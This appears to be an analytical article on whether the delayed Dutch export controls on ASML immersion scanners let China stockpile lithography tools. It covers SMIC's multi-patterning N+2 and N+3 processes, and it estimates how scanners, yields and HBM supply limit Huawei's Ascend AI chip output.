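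These figures overstate the problem because a company on a US list can also run ordinary fabs, and SMIC makes far more old chips than new ones. Most of the sales were also legal without an American licence. But the figures may also understate the problem, since the committee warns that Chinese companies "could be diverting" NXT:1980i machines bought for older chips. The committee describes no such case, but that is only weak evidence that diversion is rare, because it did not set out to look for illegal activity.

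China bought a great many immersion scanners, but a rule aimed at advanced fabs would probably have stopped well under half of those purchases, though the exact share is unknown.

### Old orders

ASML attributes the 2023 jump to a backlog of Chinese orders. Wennink told investors that most of the systems shipped to China that year had been on order since 2022. In the previous two years, Chinese customers had received "significantly less than 50 percent" of what they ordered, because worldwide demand exceeded what ASML could build. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML used the available machines to fill Chinese orders. Some of the toolmakers also told the House Select Committee that they were filling a backlog, which they said went back to 2021.

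There is no reason to doubt this, and it weakens the idea that Chinese buyers rushed to order once they heard about the Dutch rule. But it does little to defend the rule's timing, because export controls apply when a machine is shipped, regardless of when the customer ordered it. A Dutch licence requirement in October 2022 would have covered many Chinese orders that ASML had not yet filled.

The backlog makes the delay look more damaging. Through 2021 and 2022, the worldwide shortage of scanners acted as a mild export control, because China could get fewer than half of the machines it wanted. The shortage eased in 2023, between the Dutch announcement and the end of licensed deliveries. A government watching ASML's order book could have seen that many machines would go to China as soon as other customers cut back.

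Old orders also explain less of what China bought in 2024. By then the newer scanners were no longer available, and Chinese customers ordered nearly three times as many NXT:1980i machines as they had in 2023.

### Weak demand elsewhere

China's share can rise because China buys more or because everyone else buys less. Subtracting China's purchases from the totals leaves about 60 immersion scanners bought by customers elsewhere in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 39 in 2024.

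In 2023, sales rose in China and elsewhere, and China took 35 of the 44 additional machines. The objection is stronger for 2024. If the rest of the world had bought 69 scanners again, China's 90 would have been 57% of the total instead of 70%. A drop in purchases by ASML's other customers therefore contributed substantially to the often-quoted 70%.

The number of machines sold to China more than quadrupled, from 21 in 2022 to 90 in 2024. That count doesn't depend on how many machines other countries bought, but weak demand elsewhere did make the machines available. It may have done so again in 2025, when ASML's *Financial performance* for that year described DUV sales in China as stronger than expected and mainstream demand outside China as weak.

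### Was China stockpiling?

The most often cited evidence that China stockpiled scanners before the rules closed is a surge in its imports from the Netherlands, which Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform called a buying spree. Tordoir pointed out that each scanner costs tens of millions of euros, so a few dozen show up in a country's trade statistics, and that ASML's quarterly results showed the same surge.

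China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. The Dutch rule took effect that September. The jump could reflect a rush to buy before the rule, but Wennink's account of the backlog would also explain both the jump and its timing. Customs data can't settle the question because they record only when a machine crosses a border.

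Comparing different kinds of equipment tells us a little more. If Chinese chipmakers had simply been building more fabs, their purchases of all types of machine should have grown at similar rates. They did not. Between 2022 and 2024:

- Chinese spending at all five toolmakers rose by 66%.
- The number of dry lithography machines bought from ASML roughly doubled, from about 80 to 157.
- The number of immersion scanners more than quadrupled.

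China's purchases grew fastest for the equipment that Dutch licensing was most likely to restrict. This suggests stockpiling but doesn't prove it, because an order backlog could produce a similar pattern if immersion scanners had the longest waiting list.

The change in models suggests the same conclusion. Buyers who lost access to the newer scanners at the end of 2023 turned to the NXT:1980i, which the United States had just restricted for advanced fabs and the Netherlands might well restrict next. They may have wanted to secure machines while they could, but they may also have needed scanners for new 28 nm fabs and bought the only suitable model still on sale.

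Sales after September 2024 fit the stockpiling explanation less well. Customers who have bought several years' worth of equipment in advance usually stop buying for a while. China's share of ASML's sales fell at the end of 2024, and the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected it to be "a bit over 25%" of system sales in 2025. It came to 33%, and Chinese customers bought perhaps 80 more immersion scanners. Either Chinese chipmakers had a use for most of the machines they bought in 2023 and 2024, or they expected still tighter rules and kept stockpiling.

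## What can be made with immersion scanners and no EUV

The critics' second premise, that the immersion scanners China bought can make 7 nm-class chips, is correct. TSMC made such chips on the same kind of machine before SMIC did. How far beyond 7 nm the scanners can go is less certain. The limit depends more on how accurately a fab can align its patterns than on how fine a line the scanner can print.

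### The finest lines one exposure can print

By the Rayleigh formula, k1 × wavelength / NA, an immersion scanner reaches its theoretical limit at a k1 of 0.25, which ASML gives as the lowest value that physics allows:

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* specifies a resolution of 38 nm. This is a half-pitch, the width of one line in a pattern whose lines and gaps are equally wide. Chipmakers usually quote the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, which is twice as large, so the finest pitch from one exposure is 76 nm. That limit applies only to dipole illumination, which lights the mask from two opposite sides and suits lines that all run the same way. With four-sided illumination, which can handle lines in two directions, the half-pitch is 40 nm.

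Advanced chips need lines much closer together. TSMC's smallest metal pitch is 64 nm on its 16 and 12 nm processes, 40 nm on 7 nm and 28 nm on 5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (January 2023). A single immersion exposure cannot print any of these pitches.

### Printing lines closer together

Fabs get around the limit by using the scanner's lines as a scaffold for finer ones. The basic version is self-aligned double patterning (SADP):

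1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 76 nm, and the fab etches them into a temporary layer. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. The fab coats the mandrels with a thin, even film and etches the film off the flat surfaces. The film survives only as thin walls, called spacers, on both sides of each mandrel.
3. Another etch removes the mandrels but not the spacers. There are now two spacers for every original line, so the pitch is 38 nm.
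4. The fab uses a second mask to block the places where the design needs no line, and etches the remaining pattern into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the second and third steps, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for a second set. This halves the pitch again, to 19 nm. TSMC and SMIC used SAQP in their 7 nm processes, according to SemiAnalysis.

According to Semiconductor Digest, one version of self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) takes one immersion exposure, two spacer depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches. Deposition and etching machines therefore do most of the extra work, and American companies have a majority share of the markets for them. A fab that replaces EUV with multi-patterning needs more of these machines and more scanner time.

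The single exposure in that list makes only a regular grid of lines. A spacer runs all the way around its mandrel, so the grid consists of closed loops, and the fab has to cut them into separate wires with further masks. An SMIC patent application filed in China in October 2024 describes a method intended to reach a pitch of 24 nm, finer than on TSMC's 5 nm process. According to *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, the method needs one mask for the starting lines and up to four more to cut or block parts of the pattern. One layer of the chip could then take five exposures. The application shows what SMIC's engineers are trying to do, but it does not prove that they can do it in production.

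Spacers work well for long parallel lines but less well for vias, the small holes that connect one layer of wiring to the next. A fab instead divides the vias among several masks, and prints and etches each set separately. Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, modelled the lowest via layer of a 7 nm process at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The gaps between holes in their design are as small as 42 nm, but one immersion exposure cannot reliably print two holes less than 110 nm apart. This layer alone therefore needed four masks and four rounds of printing and etching.

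### Why alignment is the harder limit

Resolution is not the main difficulty in these processes. To reach a final pitch of 28 nm with SAQP, the scanner only has to print a pitch of 112 nm. SemiAnalysis calculated that this requires a k1 of 0.391, above the limit of 0.25. By the same calculation, even a dry scanner with an NA of 0.93 could produce the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process, though at a higher cost than an immersion scanner. If resolution were all that mattered, export rules meant to prevent 7 nm production would have to cover dry scanners too.

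The spacers do not have to be aligned with each other, because each one forms against the side of an existing structure. SemiAnalysis described SAQP as needing four aligned layers of lithography, which is not quite right for the lines themselves. Alignment is difficult for the cuts and vias, which the scanner must place accurately on an existing pattern.

A cut has to go all the way through one line without touching its neighbors. In a simplified case where lines and gaps are equally wide, the best cut is twice as wide as a line, and each of its edges can be off by a quarter of the pitch. That allows 19 nm of error at a pitch of 76 nm, 10 nm at 40 nm and 7 nm at 28 nm. The allowance has to cover misalignment and variation in the size of the cut and the thickness of the spacers. A cut that misses can leave two wires joined or break the wrong one.

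With SAQP, the fab can make neighbouring lines respond to different etches, so a cut meant for one line can overlap the next without damaging it. But as chentfred points out, the fab has to cut the two sets of lines separately, which takes more masks.

Each of the four masks used to print vias adds its own alignment error. In simulations by Ai and colleagues, the shape of the printed pattern had the largest effect on the final size of the holes, while misalignment mainly changed the gaps between them. Errors in either size or spacing can ruin a chip, so a scanner with perfect overlay would not be enough. Film thickness and etching also have to stay within tight limits.

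ASML has put numbers on the alignment that each node needs. Shilov (2018), in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, reported the company's generic requirements:

| Node | Overlay needed on the wafer | Overlay needed from the scanner | Immersion scanner that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 3.5 nm | 2.5 nm | NXT:1980D |
| 5 nm | 2.4 nm | 1.9 nm | NXT:2000i |

By ASML's own account, then, the older scanner was good enough for 7 nm, and 5 nm called for the newer one.

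### What the older and newer scanners can do

ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di in 2015 specifically for multi-patterning (ASML, 2015). According to Patel and colleagues, Intel and TSMC both used the NXT:1980i series for their 7 nm-class processes. The 2023 Dutch rule therefore left out a machine already proven at 7 nm.

The newer model doesn't print finer lines either. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* lists the same NA and 38 nm resolution as the NXT:1980Di. The newer scanner has better overlay, including better alignment with layers printed by an EUV machine, but the EUV alignment is of no use to a Chinese fab without EUV.

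The figures below come from ASML's specifications, including *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, and from Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. Overlay is better when one machine prints both layers than when the wafer moves between machines.

| Scanner | Overlay on the same machine | Overlay between machines | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 275 |
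| NXT:1980Fi | – | 2.5 nm | 330 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | – | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | – | 295 |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | – |

The NXT:1980Fi, the latest version of the older model, prints more wafers per hour than the newer NXT:2000i or NXT:2050i. For a fab that wanted to make as many 7 nm-class wafers as possible, losing access to the newer machines mattered little as long as it could still buy the older one.

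Newer machines help more with finer processes, but it isn't clear exactly when they become necessary. ASML wanted an overlay of 1.9 nm for 5 nm chips. The NXT:1980Di misses that target between machines, at 2.5 nm, but meets it on a single machine, at 1.6 nm. A fab could therefore send each wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers and accept delays when that scanner is busy. ASML also demonstrated 1.2 nm on a single machine at the launch, so a well-tuned NXT:1980Di can beat its specification. This may be why Patel and colleagues thought the NXT:1980i series could make 5 nm chips at acceptable yields.

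### SMIC's processes in order

According to Abt, SMIC's N+1 process, used to make the 2021 Bitcoin-mining chip, was a big jump from the 14 nm process, the last one TechInsights had seen from the company.

Huawei used the next process, N+2, for the Kirin 9000S, the processor in its 2023 Mate 60 Pro, and later for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. The Kirin 9000S contains the Arm A510, a small processor core that Qualcomm also used in a 2022 phone chip made by Samsung on a 4 nm-class process. Comparing the two versions of the core separates the manufacturing from the design unusually well. Patel and colleagues found that they performed about equally and used about as much power. This suggests that N+2 was more than a laboratory exercise, but it does not make N+2 a 4 nm process, because Patel and colleagues attributed part of the result to weaknesses in Samsung's process.

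SMIC's N+3 process appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. SMIC had not announced the process, and observers' guesses ranged from an improved N+2 to 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it by measuring the chip.

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro of autumn 2026, seems to use the same processes. According to Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, it consists of two chips bonded face to face, with most of the computing circuits on an N+3 chip and the cache memory on an N+2 chip. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If this is right, Huawei's latest improvement came from stacking and design rather than from a finer SMIC process.

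An article carried by 3DTested attributes all three processes to "equipment purchased before 2022, as well as some domestic tools". If that were true of N+3, it would weigh heavily against the critics, because the scanners China bought in the licensing gap would have contributed nothing to its best process. But examining the chip cannot confirm this, and SMIC had access to newer machines well before N+3 went into production.

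### Inside the Kirin 9030

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) is the most detailed public account of N+3 and the first public report from SemiAnalysis' teardown laboratory in Oregon. The team photographed the surface of the Kirin 9030 Pro and measured each block of circuits. It then cut through the logic and memory in two directions and examined the cross-sections with a transmission electron microscope, which can show structures a few nanometres wide. For comparison, it did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6.

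N6 is a good match because it is also an improved 7 nm process, but TSMC makes it with EUV.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch (the silicon ridges that form transistors) | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer, M0 | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next metal layer, M1 | 38 nm | 57 nm |
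| Pitch of M2 | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The density figures are weighted averages for two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element called a flip-flop (40%), rather than counts of the transistors on each chip. They therefore describe how tightly the process can pack logic. N+3's advantage of about 5% comes entirely from its shorter cells, since the gate pitch is the same. SMIC shortened the cells partly by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6.

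SMIC's M0 layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, below the 38 nm that self-aligned double patterning (SADP) can reach, so it requires another round of spacers, called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). The cross-sections also contain signs of SAQP. The widths of the M0 lines alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, as small differences between spacers would produce, and the fin spacing fits a printed grid of 128 nm divided by four. M1 and M2, at 38 and 40 nm, are just within the range of SADP. N6, by contrast, needs only double patterning for its metal layers.

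These are inferences from the shapes, because a cross-section does not show which exposures produced them. Ahmad and Wagner therefore do not say which N6 layers TSMC printed with EUV.

Ahmad and Wagner also call the comparison in their own title cherry-picked. A single pitch is a poor measure of the whole process. Intel's most advanced chips have a smallest metal pitch of 36 nm, which is looser than SMIC's. But that pitch is for the M0 layer, which only connects transistors within a small cell, and Intel moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room at the front.

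The teardown also allows a density estimate for N+2. N+2's standard cells were 252 nm high with a gate pitch of about 63 nm, so each took up 22% more area than on N+3. If the cells were otherwise alike, N+2 has about 93 million transistors per mm². Its smallest metal pitch was about 40 nm, so SMIC could pattern its metal layers with SADP and did not need SAQP for M0 until N+3.

The difference between N+2 and N+3 bears on the timing of the Dutch rules. N+2 has roughly the dimensions for which ASML considered the NXT:1980i sufficient. N+3 lies between ASML's 7 nm and 5 nm cases, and interpolating between their metal pitches gives a scanner overlay requirement of roughly 2.1 nm. The NXT:1980Di meets this only when the same machine prints both layers, while the NXT:2000i and later models meet it more easily. The newer scanners that reached China in 2023 may therefore have helped SMIC more with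 N+3 than with the N+2 chip in the Mate 60 Pro. This calculation is rough, and SMIC has not said which machines it uses.

### How the phone performs

The denser process let Huawei fit more onto a chip of about the same size as its predecessor. One type of processor core, which Huawei had hardly redesigned, shrank by about 22%, mostly because of the new process. Huawei used the space for another core, larger caches and a bigger graphics processor, which ran 70–79% faster in two standard tests.

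Even so, Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro at about the level of Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021. The fast cores in Apple's M5 are 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's fastest. The gap in energy efficiency is larger. Apple's low-power core delivers 20% more performance than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

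Lithography explains only part of this gap. Apple and Qualcomm also have more advanced core designs, and TSMC makes their chips on processes newer than N6, so a Kirin made on N6 would presumably still trail them. The density figures are therefore better evidence than the phone tests of what SMIC can make with immersion scanners, though the phone tests better reflect what a Chinese customer gets.

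### What to call N+3

Analysts mostly agree on the measurements of SMIC's N+3 process but disagree about which node to call it. TechInsights calls it a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, though the title of its article includes the phrase "How Close SMIC Is to 5nm". Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* places N+3 between 7 and 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner describe it as a third-generation 7 nm process with the density of N6. Techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* accepts either 7 nm-class or roughly 6 nm-class.

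These descriptions are compatible, because N6 is a denser version of TSMC's 7 nm process. Bùi goes further, rating N+3 slightly above other companies' 6 nm-class processes and N+2 about equal to N6. The estimate of 93 million transistors per mm² puts N+2 clearly below N6 in density, so Bùi's rating of N+2 looks too generous.

Huawei's own density figures can mislead because they aren't comparable with the densities that analysts calculate for TSMC's processes. A paper by He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's chip business, gives about 155 million transistors per mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for the Kirin 9050 Pro, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The first figure is over a third higher than SemiAnalysis' for the same chip, so Huawei must be counting differently. Stacking two chips in the space of one also raises the second figure.

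### The 2023 forecast of a true 5 nm chip

Patel and colleagues predicted a true 5 nm chip for 2025 or 2026. They expected its process, which they called N+3, to pack more than 130 million transistors into each mm².

SMIC's N+3 process arrived on time but was less dense than forecast. Its 113.4 million transistors per mm² are 13% below the forecast threshold and about 18% below TSMC's N5, which has roughly 138 million by the same measure. SMIC achieved a little over half of the predicted increase from N+2's estimated 93 million. Huawei's newest processor apparently still uses N+3, and no true 5 nm chip from SMIC has come to light as of late 2026.

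The result is somewhat credible because SemiAnalysis published both articles and Afzal Ahmad worked on both. The firm had good reason to find a 5 nm process if one existed.

Patel and colleagues may still have judged the technology correctly. Their forecast was conditional on unchanged restrictions, but by the end of 2023 advanced fabs had lost access to both the older and the newer scanners. SMIC may have missed 5 nm because of that loss, because multi-patterning proved harder than expected, or because Huawei preferred a process it could get into phones by 2025. The teardown can't show which explanation is right, but it does rule out the critics' strongest claim, that the controls made no difference and SMIC reached 5 nm on schedule anyway.

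The forecast's other number, an extra cost of about 20% per wafer, is rounded up from 16.5–18% (0.30 × 55–60%). The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what counts as lithography. SAQP adds deposition and etching steps as well as exposures, and if the 55–60% excludes those extra steps, the true increase is larger.

The calculation leaves out defective chips, which can easily add more to the cost than the lithography does. If a wafer costs 17% more and yields 20% fewer good chips, each good chip costs about 46% more, within the 40–50% range that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5 nm process.

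A teardown cannot measure such costs, though Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because SMIC had shrunk the metal pitch aggressively with DUV multi-patterning.

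## Whether scanners are what limits China's output of advanced chips

The critics' third premise is that the supply of scanners limits how many 7 nm-class chips China makes. But later stages of production can also limit output. Defects ruin some of the dies, the pieces of silicon cut from each wafer, and an AI chip needs memory and packaging before anyone can use it. A rough calculation shows how much output a given number of scanners can support.

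### From scanners to wafers

The 2023 estimate by Patel and colleagues for SMIC's first 7 nm fab multiplies scanners by exposures an hour and hours in a month, then divides by exposures per wafer:

15 × 165 × 720 / 60 = 29,700 wafers a month

The figure of 165 wafers an hour is half the rate ASML advertises for the NXT:1980Fi, because the estimate assumes that SMIC uses twice as much light per exposure as ASML specifies. But the estimate also assumes that SMIC had the slower NXT:1980Di, and half of that machine's advertised rate is about 138. At that speed the fab makes just under 25,000 wafers. The figure of 60 exposures, on the other hand, understates output, because only about 40 of the layers are critical and a fab can print many of the rest on older or simpler machines.

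No scanner runs all month. It stops for maintenance and calibration, and it stands idle when no wafer is ready. Keeping the 15 scanners and the 165 exposures an hour, monthly output varies like this:

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Running all the time | Running 85% of the time | Running 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44,600 | 37,900 | 31,200 |
| 60 | 29,700 | 25,200 | 20,800 |
| 80 | 22,300 | 18,900 | 15,600 |

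The last row is a guess at a process such as N+3, where quadruple patterning adds cuts and therefore exposures. SMIC has not published the real numbers. Patel and colleagues also repeated a Chinese rumour that the same fab would make 50,000 wafers a month. At that output and 50 exposures per wafer, each scanner would have to make about 230 exposures an hour without stopping.

In the middle case of the table, one scanner supports about 1,700 wafers a month. A fab needs about 12 scanners for 20,000 wafers a month, 27 for 45,000 and 60 for 100,000. At 80 exposures per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would need about 80 scanners. China has bought roughly 230 immersion scanners since October 2022, so the country as a whole owns far more than its 7 nm-class lines need.

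An advanced fab can still run short of scanners, because the rules restrict what it may buy and other fabs want to keep their machines. By September 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced ASML immersion scanners, shared among all its processes, and had many more on order. They expected the first 7 nm fab to have its full set of 15 by mid-2024. If that schedule held, some of the 15 arrived during the licensing gap.

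### From wafers to working dies

Large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of dies with no defect is:

yield = exp(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Patel and colleagues had heard that D was about 0.14 for SMIC's N+2 process, roughly twice TSMC's. In a more pessimistic example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, which implies a D of about 0.26.

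The table applies both values to a phone processor and to the dies in two generations of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard formula that excludes incomplete dies at the edge.

| Die | Dies per wafer | Working dies, D = 0.14 | Working dies, D = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 140 mm² | 449 | 369 (82%) | 312 (69%) |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 143 | 82 (57%) | 51 (35%) |
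| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 80 | 32 (39%) | 14 (18%) |

The Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950 each contain two dies. Depending on the defect density, one wafer yields enough working dies for 7 to 16 910Cs or 25 to 41 950s. Each 950 contains 40% less silicon than a 910C, but the total area of working silicon per wafer still rises by half at the lower defect density and doubles at the higher one. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

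Better yield can raise output as much as new scanners can. If SMIC cut its defect density from 0.26 to 0.14, it would get more than twice as many working 910C dies from the same wafers, about as many as it would get by doubling its scanner fleet.

The formula is crude because it treats every defect as fatal, although a designer can often switch off a faulty part of the chip and sell the rest. It also leaves out dies that work but run too slowly or too hot, a loss that Patel and colleagues considered more important but could not measure. They wrote that 30,000 wafers a month could supply over 10 million dies a year for Nvidia's H100 AI chip even at a 50% yield, but that yield is too generous. At their own defect density, only about a third of the 814 mm² dies would work, which gives about 7 million a year.

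### What SMIC's capacity is thought to be

SMIC does not publish a figure for its 7 nm-class lines, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. An earlier SemiAnalysis article put the 2025 figure at nearly 50,000. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that all of China was making fewer than 20,000, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's sources said the country wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030.

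The figures may conflict partly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, meaning what the lines could process when fully running, while Nikkei reported output. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, on one reason the two might differ. He told analysts that SMIC had bought some key equipment early and might still lack the supporting equipment, so the machines "may not be able to form production lines this year".

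Zhao did not name the machines or the process they were for, but scanners are an obvious candidate because SMIC had good reason to buy them before the rules tightened. If scanners are idle, the shortage is of other tools, perhaps the mostly American etching and deposition machines that multi-patterning uses heavily. Their makers have needed licences to supply advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, with no gap like the Dutch one. Patel and colleagues claimed in 2023 that SMIC was getting round the licence requirement by ordering such tools for 28 nm lines and using them for 7 nm.

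Some evidence also suggests that scanners are a bottleneck. Shilov (2025), in *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend dies, and that packaging and assembly take two more. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer. Shilov suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the better immersion scanners or a less efficient fab. A long production time doesn't by itself reduce monthly output, since a fab can work on more wafers at once, but it could be a sign that wafers are waiting for a busy machine. Extra patterning steps would also lengthen it.

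A third estimate, from the bank UBS, is of little help because its meaning is unclear. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean that China had capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 on all processes from 28 nm down, which would make the 7 nm-class share much smaller. But the sentence it quotes refers to the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs, so the figure may be the capacity they added that year.

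SMIC's later results contain no direct information about 7 nm production. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers every process. In November the company announced record third-quarter revenue, which Zhao credited to demand for AI-related chips. But the examples in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) are power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which needs a 7 nm-class process.

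According to AnySilicon, SMIC added about 8,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in the second quarter, across all its processes. Zhao had forecast about 40,000 for the whole year. At that rate, even if SMIC used all of the new capacity for 7 nm-class chips, it would need two years to get from 20,000 wafers a month to the target of 100,000. Reaching the target sooner would mean converting older lines or relying on other companies.

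### Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, used to make only older kinds of chip. It can now make 7 nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters sources cited in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei reportedly helped, and the Chinese AI chip designer Biren plans to use the line.

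Hua Hong's entry into advanced chipmaking shows how scanners that China bought for ordinary chips could later add to its advanced output. The volume is small, and several thousand wafers a month need only about two to five scanners. Hua Hong may be using older ASML machines, according to heise. Until September 2024, a company that made only older chips could buy the NXT:1980i without a licence. No public evidence shows which scanners Hua Hong uses or when it bought them.

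Huawei is also building fabs with several partners. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues cite reporting that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Nothing published since suggests they have come close. Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 covers the whole country, and Tom's Hardware described the Huawei-linked companies in early 2026 as still building pilot lines and development capacity.

### Dies from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

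The number of AI chips Huawei ships is a poor measure of what SMIC can make, because TSMC made many of the dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 800,000. But Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

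Huawei could have made all the Ascend chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025 from its stock of TSMC dies. In 2025 it needed about 1.46 million dies, two for each of 653,000 910Cs and one for each 910B. In 2024, when most of the chips were 910Bs, it needed 0.5 to 0.76 million. Even if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, the total would be below the 2.9 million dies in the stock. SMIC also made Ascend dies in those years, so part of the TSMC stock lasted beyond 2025.

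HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips, also came from abroad. The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month alone Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, and China's total from all suppliers came to 13 million. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Critics say China stockpiled scanners in a similar way, but the HBM stockpile contributed much more to its AI chip output in 2025.

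The American government's figure for 2025 was far lower, at most 200,000 Ascend chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues considered it "significantly off the mark". Much of the difference arises because the American figure covers only chips made in China, while the estimates of about 800,000 include those with TSMC dies. Shilov reports that JP Morgan forecast 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies for Huawei in 2025, enough for at most 325,000 two-die chips. Turning a blank wafer into a finished product takes eight months, so wafers that SMIC started after April would not have become usable chips that year. A figure near 200,000 is therefore plausible.

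The definitions don't explain all of the difference between the estimates. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, about four times JP Morgan's estimate. They thought Huawei would leave many of the dies unused because it didn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Memory as the limit in 2026

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, and it reaches that figure by adding up the memory available for them:

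| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The estimate for Chinese HBM starts with the wafers CXMT sets aside for it, which SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI gives Huawei 75% of the result, adds a tenth as much from XMC, and allows five months for wafers to become finished chips. Together, this delay and the assumption that CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December 2026 cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

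For the older chips, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile of 13 million stacks and subtracts what Huawei has already used. That leaves enough for 280,000 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2025 adds enough for another 150,000. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling figures from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative. However, the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

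Epoch AI describes HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production, but its model cannot prove this because it assumes HBM remains the binding constraint through 2028. In a footnote, Epoch AI states this assumption and says its results would be upper limits if logic dies or packaging ran out first. Half of the chips in its 2026 estimate contain no HBM, so something else must limit their number, whether wafers, packaging or orders. Epoch AI takes that number from a reported Huawei production plan.

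Based on the yield table, SMIC would need about 5,500 to 10,700 wafers a month to make all the dies for those 1.5 million chips if a fifth of the packages failed. That is well below even Nikkei's figure, so SMIC could probably make the dies if it gave them priority.

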